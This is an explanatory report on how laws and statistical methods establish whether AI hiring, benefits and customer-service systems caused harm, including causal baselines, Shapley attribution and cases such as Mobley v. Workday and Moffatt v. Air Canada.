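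Utah's agreements suspend some licensing rules for a limited time and do not certify that the product is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from implying that the state endorses its technology. It also allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with outside auditors the state has vetted. If the records include skin tone, such an auditor could check whether errors are more common for patients with some skin tones than others.

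### Who must test and report

As of December 2026, few laws that apply to AI résumé screeners require anyone to test them for discrimination, and fewer require anyone to report harm.

| Law | When it applies | Duty to test for bias | Duty to report harm to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Since July 2023 | Employer, every year | None |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Since January 1, 2026 | None | None |
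| Colorado's SB 26-189 | From January 1, 2027 | None | None |
| EU AI Act, for résumé screeners | From December 2, 2027 | Provider must check its data for bias | Provider, for serious incidents |

In Illinois, HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. They must give notice that they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), but they do not have to test it for discrimination, so an employer that never calculates an impact ratio may be breaking the ban without knowing it.

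Colorado has moved away from testing. Its 2024 AI law required deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems' impact every year and tell the state's attorney general if they found discrimination. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a narrower replacement in May. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

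The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, kinds of training data, known limitations and important updates. Deployers must tell people that such a system is in use. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to request more information, such as the system's name and version. The person can also ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, but the deployer only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

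These notices will tell rejected applicants that a screener was involved, which addresses one reason that discrimination goes unreported, but applicants will still not know how the screener treated anyone else. Deployers must keep records showing that they complied with the act for three years, but those records need not include applicants' race or each group's selection rate. An investigator may therefore be able to identify which version of a model rejected someone, but not whether it rejected one group more often than another.

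Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company that receives notice of a violation generally has 60 days to correct it before the attorney general can sue. The legislature funded the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee for the extra work. People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, which the act leaves in place.

The Colorado act mostly does not cover ordinary question-answering assistants. It exempts technology that answers questions in natural language if nobody intends or markets it for these decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. An assistant that gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline would normally be exempt. The act also exempts most uses by hospitals and clinics, but not decisions about their own staff.

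The EU AI Act has the most extensive duties to monitor AI systems and report harm. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for those systems. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. In practice, the monitoring and reporting duties start on the same dates.

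Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short to assess a résumé screener, because an employer might need a year to learn how well its new staff perform.

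Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose assistant is usually not high-risk, but since August 2025 Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office.

A *serious incident* includes a death, serious harm to health, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which can include discrimination. For a high-risk system, Article 73 requires the provider to notify national authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days for a death. An impact ratio of 0.70 may not be enough to trigger a report, because the ratio alone does not show that the screener caused the disparity.

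## Establishing whether the model caused the harm

A poor impact ratio or a run of wrong answers shows that something went wrong while a model was in use. To find out whether the model was responsible, an investigator compares the harm with a baseline:

effect of the model = harm with the model − harm under the baseline

Nobody can watch the same applicant go through the same hiring round twice, once with the screening model and once without it. The baseline therefore has to come from other people, another period or a rerun of old cases. The baseline also depends on what "without the model" means.

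### Choosing the baseline

Suppose an employer's new résumé screener rejects 200 of every 1,000 applicants who could do the job well. The table compares the screener with four things the employer might have done instead.

| Alternative | Good applicants turned away, per 1,000 | Effect of the new screener |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, with interviews given out by lottery | 600 | 400 fewer |
| The old keyword filter | 260 | 60 fewer |
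| Recruiters reading every résumé | 180 | 20 more |
| A better model at the same price | 150 | 50 more |

All four results are correct, but each uses a different baseline, and the right baseline depends on the question. An employer that wants to know whether its upgrade helped should compare the screener with the old filter. Someone who objects to replacing recruiters with software is comparing it with human judgement. The better model matters in US disparate-impact law because it may be a less discriminatory alternative. A lottery is a weak baseline because almost any tool looks good compared with one.

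The human baseline needs to be measured as carefully as the model, because recruiters also treat groups unequally. A screener with a racial gap of 2 percentage points reduces the gap if recruiters' own decisions have a gap of 3 points, but doubles it if theirs is 1 point.

A model can also harm particular people while reducing the total number harmed. The drop from 260 to 200 could mean that the new screener accepts 120 good applicants whom the old filter would have rejected, and rejects 60 whom the old one would have accepted. The employer could identify the 60 people who lost their chance because of the change by running both tools on the same résumés, but not by comparing the two totals.

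### When two causes act together

Organisations often change several things at once. Suppose an employer replaces its screening model and, in the same month, halves the time recruiters get to check the results. The table shows the share of good applicants wrongly rejected under each combination of model and checking time.

| | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 4% |
| New model | 3% | 9% |

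Wrongful rejections rose by 7 percentage points, from 2% to 9%. The new model adds only 1 point when recruiters review carefully, because they catch most of its mistakes, but 5 points when they review hastily. Cutting review time adds 2 points with the old model and 6 with the new one. The separate effects of the two changes, 1 point and 2 points, account for only 3 of the 7 points. The other 4 appear only when both changes are present, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

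We also can't divide the harm between the two changes by asking how much would disappear if the employer reversed only one of them. Restoring the old model would remove 5 points and restoring careful review would remove 6, which adds up to 11 points when the total harm is only 7.

Averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders gives shares that add up. The model added 1 point if it changed first and 5 if it changed second, so its average is 3. The average for the review is (2 + 6) ÷ 2, or 4. Each average is a *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members.

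The split of 3 and 4 is a convention, because nothing in the data requires the two orders to count equally. The split also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the review became hasty only because the employer both dismissed some recruiters and set a time limit, and neither step alone would have made a difference. An analyst who counts these steps as two causes averages over three changes, and each gets 2.33 points, so the model's share falls from 3 to 2.33 although the facts are the same.

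The four percentages in the table are more useful than any split. The employer can see from them that restoring careful review would reduce wrongful rejections to 3%, while going back to the old model would reduce them to 4%.

### Designs that supply a baseline

*Random assignment*, used in the Kenyan trials of AI Consult, gives the most reliable baseline. The groups with and without the tool then differ only by chance in everything else, even in things nobody recorded.

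Random assignment is harder in hiring because applicants compete with each other. If the screener moves one applicant up the list for a vacancy, it moves another down, and that person may be in the comparison group. The employer can avoid this by assigning whole vacancies instead of individual applicants. The cost is precision, because people who apply for the same vacancy tend to have similar results. To allow for this, analysts divide the number of applicants by:

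1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of applicants per vacancy, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 applicants per vacancy and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 10,000 applications provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

An employer that intends to use the tool everywhere can still study its effects through a *staggered rollout*. The employer introduces the tool at a few branches each month, ideally in random order, and compares them with branches that are still waiting. Anything that affects all branches alike, such as a seasonal rush of applicants, then does not distort the comparison. If managers volunteer their branches instead, the early branches may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being better run or more overworked.

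Analysts also have to avoid using branches that already have the tool as the baseline for branches that get it later. Suppose the wrongful rejection rate rises by 1 percentage point in each month of use as recruiters check less. In a late branch's first month with the tool, its rate rises by 1 point, but so does the rate at a branch that started earlier. Comparing the two would suggest that the tool has no effect.

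Often the tool is already in use and nobody planned a study. The analyst can then compare users who have a feature with users who don't, before and after it was switched on. In this example, the gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, in percentage points.

| | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that turned the tool on | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Employers that left it off | 3 | 5 | +2 |

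The gap grew by 3 points where the tool was on. It also grew by 2 points where the tool was off, perhaps because a weak job market hurt one group more, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Subtracting the 2 points leaves an estimated effect of 1 point. Economists call this method *difference in differences*.

The 1 point can be attributed to the tool only if, without it, the gap would have grown by the same amount at both kinds of employer. Employers may have turned the tool on because applications were increasing quickly, and overloaded recruiters might have widened the gap anyway. The analyst can check whether the gaps moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven. The difference in differences is also less precise than the four gaps used to calculate it. If each gap has a standard error of 0.5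 points, the difference in differences has a standard error of 1 point, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 3 points.

A provider or deployer can also swap a single component and hold everything else fixed. For example, it can run last month's applications through the old and new models with the same prompt, job descriptions and cut-off. Any change in the scores must come from the model, apart from random variation between runs. The same technique can test a new data source for an assistant or a different cut-off. It takes few resources and exposes nobody to harm, but it measures only changes in the output. To learn how decisions change, the employer would need recruiters to work with both versions. The result also holds only while the other components stay the same, so a swap tested under careful review would have shown the 1-point effect and missed the 5-point one.

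### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

The effect of giving people a model's output can differ from what the output alone would suggest. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for certain nonviolent felonies, such as fraud, larceny and drug offences. The state wanted to imprison fewer people who were unlikely to reoffend. Judges could ignore the score.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first circulated in 2019, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac used the introduction of the scores to estimate their effect. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores, and shorter sentences to people with low scores, than they would have without the scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

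This was partly because judges had aims besides preventing crime. The tool gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency and kept doing so. The researchers also found signs that racial disparities grew in the courts that used the scores most.

Testing the scores against later arrests would not have revealed any of this, because it would only have measured how well the tool predicts. Stevenson and Doleac measured what changed when judges received the scores. Their baseline was how judges sentenced without scores, including any biases the judges already had. The study did not use random assignment, so its conclusions depend on separating the effect of the scores from other changes in Virginia's courts.

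### *Mobley v. Workday*: can a software vendor be liable?

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools involves many of the same problems. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, starting in 2017, and every employer turned him down.

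Workday was not the employer, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. Mobley then filed a more detailed one, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let it proceed on an *agency theory*. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Lin reasoned that if employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable too, whether they use people or software to do it.

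Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agency liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers.

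The complaint also had to make it plausible that the tools caused the rejections. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, from a database of civil-rights cases, Lin relied on the number and variety of jobs Mobley was rejected for, the timing of the rejections and the allegation that Workday trained its tools on biased data. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

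At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that the software discriminated. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but software applying a lawful rule, such as a certificate requirement, could also reject someone within minutes.

A long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it may seem. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, independent of the others, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offer. But people's chances differ, so some would have a much lower chance of an offer for reasons unrelated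 to race, age or disability. Mobley's record of rejections is a good reason to investigate the tools, but it cannot show what would have happened without them.

### The May 2025 order

Four other people over 40 joined Mobley, saying that they too had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a *collective action*, which people in a similar position can choose to join. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), they must eventually show a significant disparate impact on people over 40, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the impact.

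The order discusses Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Lin disagreed, and held that a person with a "low" score could qualify. A person can belong to the collective only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the person automatically.

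Lin also distinguished between the software and the employer's own choices. If an employer uses Workday's product to sort applicants by the employer's criteria alone, the product is no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday is not liable. But if a disparity exists, it may be hard to tell from the data whether it came from Workday's algorithms or from the preferences of the employers who use them. Lin left that question for later, when both sides would have evidence.

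Workday objected that the plaintiffs had different qualifications and that the tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin replied that in most large disparate-impact cases the effect varies across regions or divisions, and that plaintiffs can still use statistics to prove the overall effect of a common policy.

The order also affects which baseline the plaintiffs need. To seek an injunction ordering Workday to stop, they do not have to show that they would have got the job. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so the relevant comparison is between how older and younger applicants are treated. A claim for money is different because a person who would have been rejected anyway may have lost nothing. The same tool could therefore have made thousands of people compete on unequal terms but caused financial loss to only a few of them.

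This was an early and limited victory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard that Mobley met as a low bar. The victory mainly allowed other applicants to receive notice of the case and join it.

In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. Workday argued that these were separate products with different algorithms, but Clearinghouse reports that Lin left that dispute for later as well.

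On March 6, 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that Lin also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not say how the tools could have detected either condition. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The plaintiffs therefore cannot obtain this data, which may be some of the most direct evidence of how the tools treat different groups.

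### The plaintiffs' case for a class action

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would let a few people sue on behalf of many. They allege that the company's software puts applicants at a disadvantage if they are over 40, disabled, female or Black.

The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI to recognise good applicants using information about employers' current workers. If an employer's staff are mostly young and white, the software could learn to prefer people who resemble them. A tool could plausibly discriminate this way without being given a person's race or age. A graduation year reveals roughly how old someone is, and the plaintiffs say Mobley's résumé could have signalled his race because it lists Morehouse, a historically Black college. Workday disputes the claim about training.

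A plausible mechanism does not establish the size or even the direction of the effect. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Those were different systems with different prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how Workday's tools behave, and those tools need to be tested directly.

The case for trying the claims together is stronger than the plaintiffs' evidence of causation. If thousands of employers use the same feature, one good study could answer the main question for every applicant the feature scored. Most applicants would have too little at stake to pay for such a study if they had to sue alone.

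### Workday's reply

Workday has long denied that its tools discriminate. It told Fortune (2025) that the tools "do not make hiring decisions", that its customers keep full control, and that it does not train the tools to use or identify traits such as race, age or disability. The last point is a weaker defense against a claim of disparate impact than against a claim of disparate treatment, as the deduction for career breaks showed.

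On November 10, 2026 the company opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- Customers configure the tools. The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up.
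- Employers' recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine one job at a time whether Workday acted as an agent.
- For the great majority of those who joined the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had one of the features on and at nearly 500 that did not.
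- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain none, and gave no opinion on causation.

The comparison between 112 and nearly 500 employers resembles the design that compares users with a feature on and off. It weakens one of the plaintiffs' arguments, because if people receive as many rejections where the features are off, a large number of rejections is not evidence that the features caused them.

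It is poor evidence that the features have no effect, though, because "rejection or silence" is the usual result of any job application. Suppose employers without the features reject 92% of older applicants and employers with them reject 95%. Nearly every declaration would describe a rejection in both cases, yet an older applicant's chance of success would be more than a third lower with the features (5% instead of 8%). The comparison also lacks younger applicants, so it cannot show whether the features widened a gap between age groups. And the employers that switched the features on may differ from the others in size, industry or number of applicants.

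Because the ages are missing, the plaintiffs cannot calculate an impact ratio by age, and Workday cannot use the same records to show that the ratio is acceptable. In the May 2025 order, Lin suggested using graduation years in place of age to decide whom to notify. Analysts could also use graduation years to calculate the ratio, but they would misclassify some people, such as those who studied late. This can distort the gap, as errors in estimating race do.

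The most serious weakness is that the expert does not address causation. Lin is deciding whether the applicants can sue together, not whether the tools discriminate, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove causation yet. But it is one of the three things they must eventually prove, and they need a way to prove it for the whole group. Otherwise Workday can argue that causation has to be examined separately for each job.

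Workday's point about control also has some merit, because a model's scores can't influence an employer who never opens them. But a score can still cause harm when a recruiter makes the final decision. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers largely reproduced a model's bias. The records could show how often Workday's customers follow its scores.

Workday and its customers hold data that would allow a better study. Analysts could measure a feature's effect on decisions by comparing how interview rates for older and younger applicants changed at employers that switched it on partway through the period and at employers that left it off. They could also rescore stored applications after changing only the graduation year and other signs of age, which would help separate the effect of Workday's algorithms from that of employers' preferences. Workday's contracts normally bar it from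 looking at applicants' personal data, but they make an exception for court orders.

Lin has set the hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. Neither side has yet shown in court whether the tools disadvantage anyone.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The parties in *Mobley* dispute whether the software caused any harm. The harm in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair is beyond dispute, but several causes produced it together.

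From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being wrong, and officials examined the riskiest ones by hand. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data-protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted years earlier.

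Much of the damage came from how the authority treated families after officials had selected them. If parents could not prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit. Under this rule, a family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 would have to repay all €10,000, rather than the few hundred euros that a proportionate rule would require. The authority refused payment plans to many parents it labelled fraudsters, and until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes.

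The model influenced which families came under suspicion, and the repayment rule determined how much those families had to repay. A biased model would still have subjected some families to unfair checks under a proportionate rule, but far fewer of them would have been ruined. Officials would also have ruined people under the harsh rule without the model, as they did in 2014 when they stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the agency that arranged the families' childcare. The model and the rule interacted, like the new screening model and hasty review, so no single percentage describes the model's contribution.

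The Dutch government offered €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, without waiting to establish whether the model had caused the harm. Parents were eligible whether or not the model had selected them.

### Responsibility without causal shares

Courts can also decide who must pay without dividing the harm among its causes. In 2022 Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

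In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, rejecting the company's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare.

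The tribunal had to establish that Moffatt relied on the false answer and lost money as a result, but it didn't need to know why the answer was false. Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the fault could have been in a model, an outdated document or a badly written script. The airline was responsible whichever it was. Causation was also unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, while a rejected job applicant has no comparable evidence.

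Connecticut has applied a similar principle to hiring in SB 5, which took effect on October 1, 2026 and bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Lin's 2024 order relied on a similar rule in federal law, that employers cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to somebody else.

Such a rule determines who is responsible for any harm, but an applicant still needs evidence that the employer's screener put a group at a disadvantage. An employer that has to pay may also try to recover the money from its vendor, and the two companies may then have to argue about what caused the harm.

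Where the law does require proof that a particular cause was responsible, the standard is often "more likely than not". In some US cases about drugs and chemicals, courts have treated this as requiring evidence that the product at least doubled the risk. In the earlier screening example, whether the model meets this standard depends on how careful the employer's review was. With careful review, the new model raised wrongful rejections from 2% to 3%, so about one in three of them was due to the model. With hasty review, it raised them from 4% to 9%, so five in nine were. Both figures assume that the new model never accepted anyone whom the old one would have rejected. A rejected applicant could therefore meet the standard against the vendor only if the employer had also been careless.
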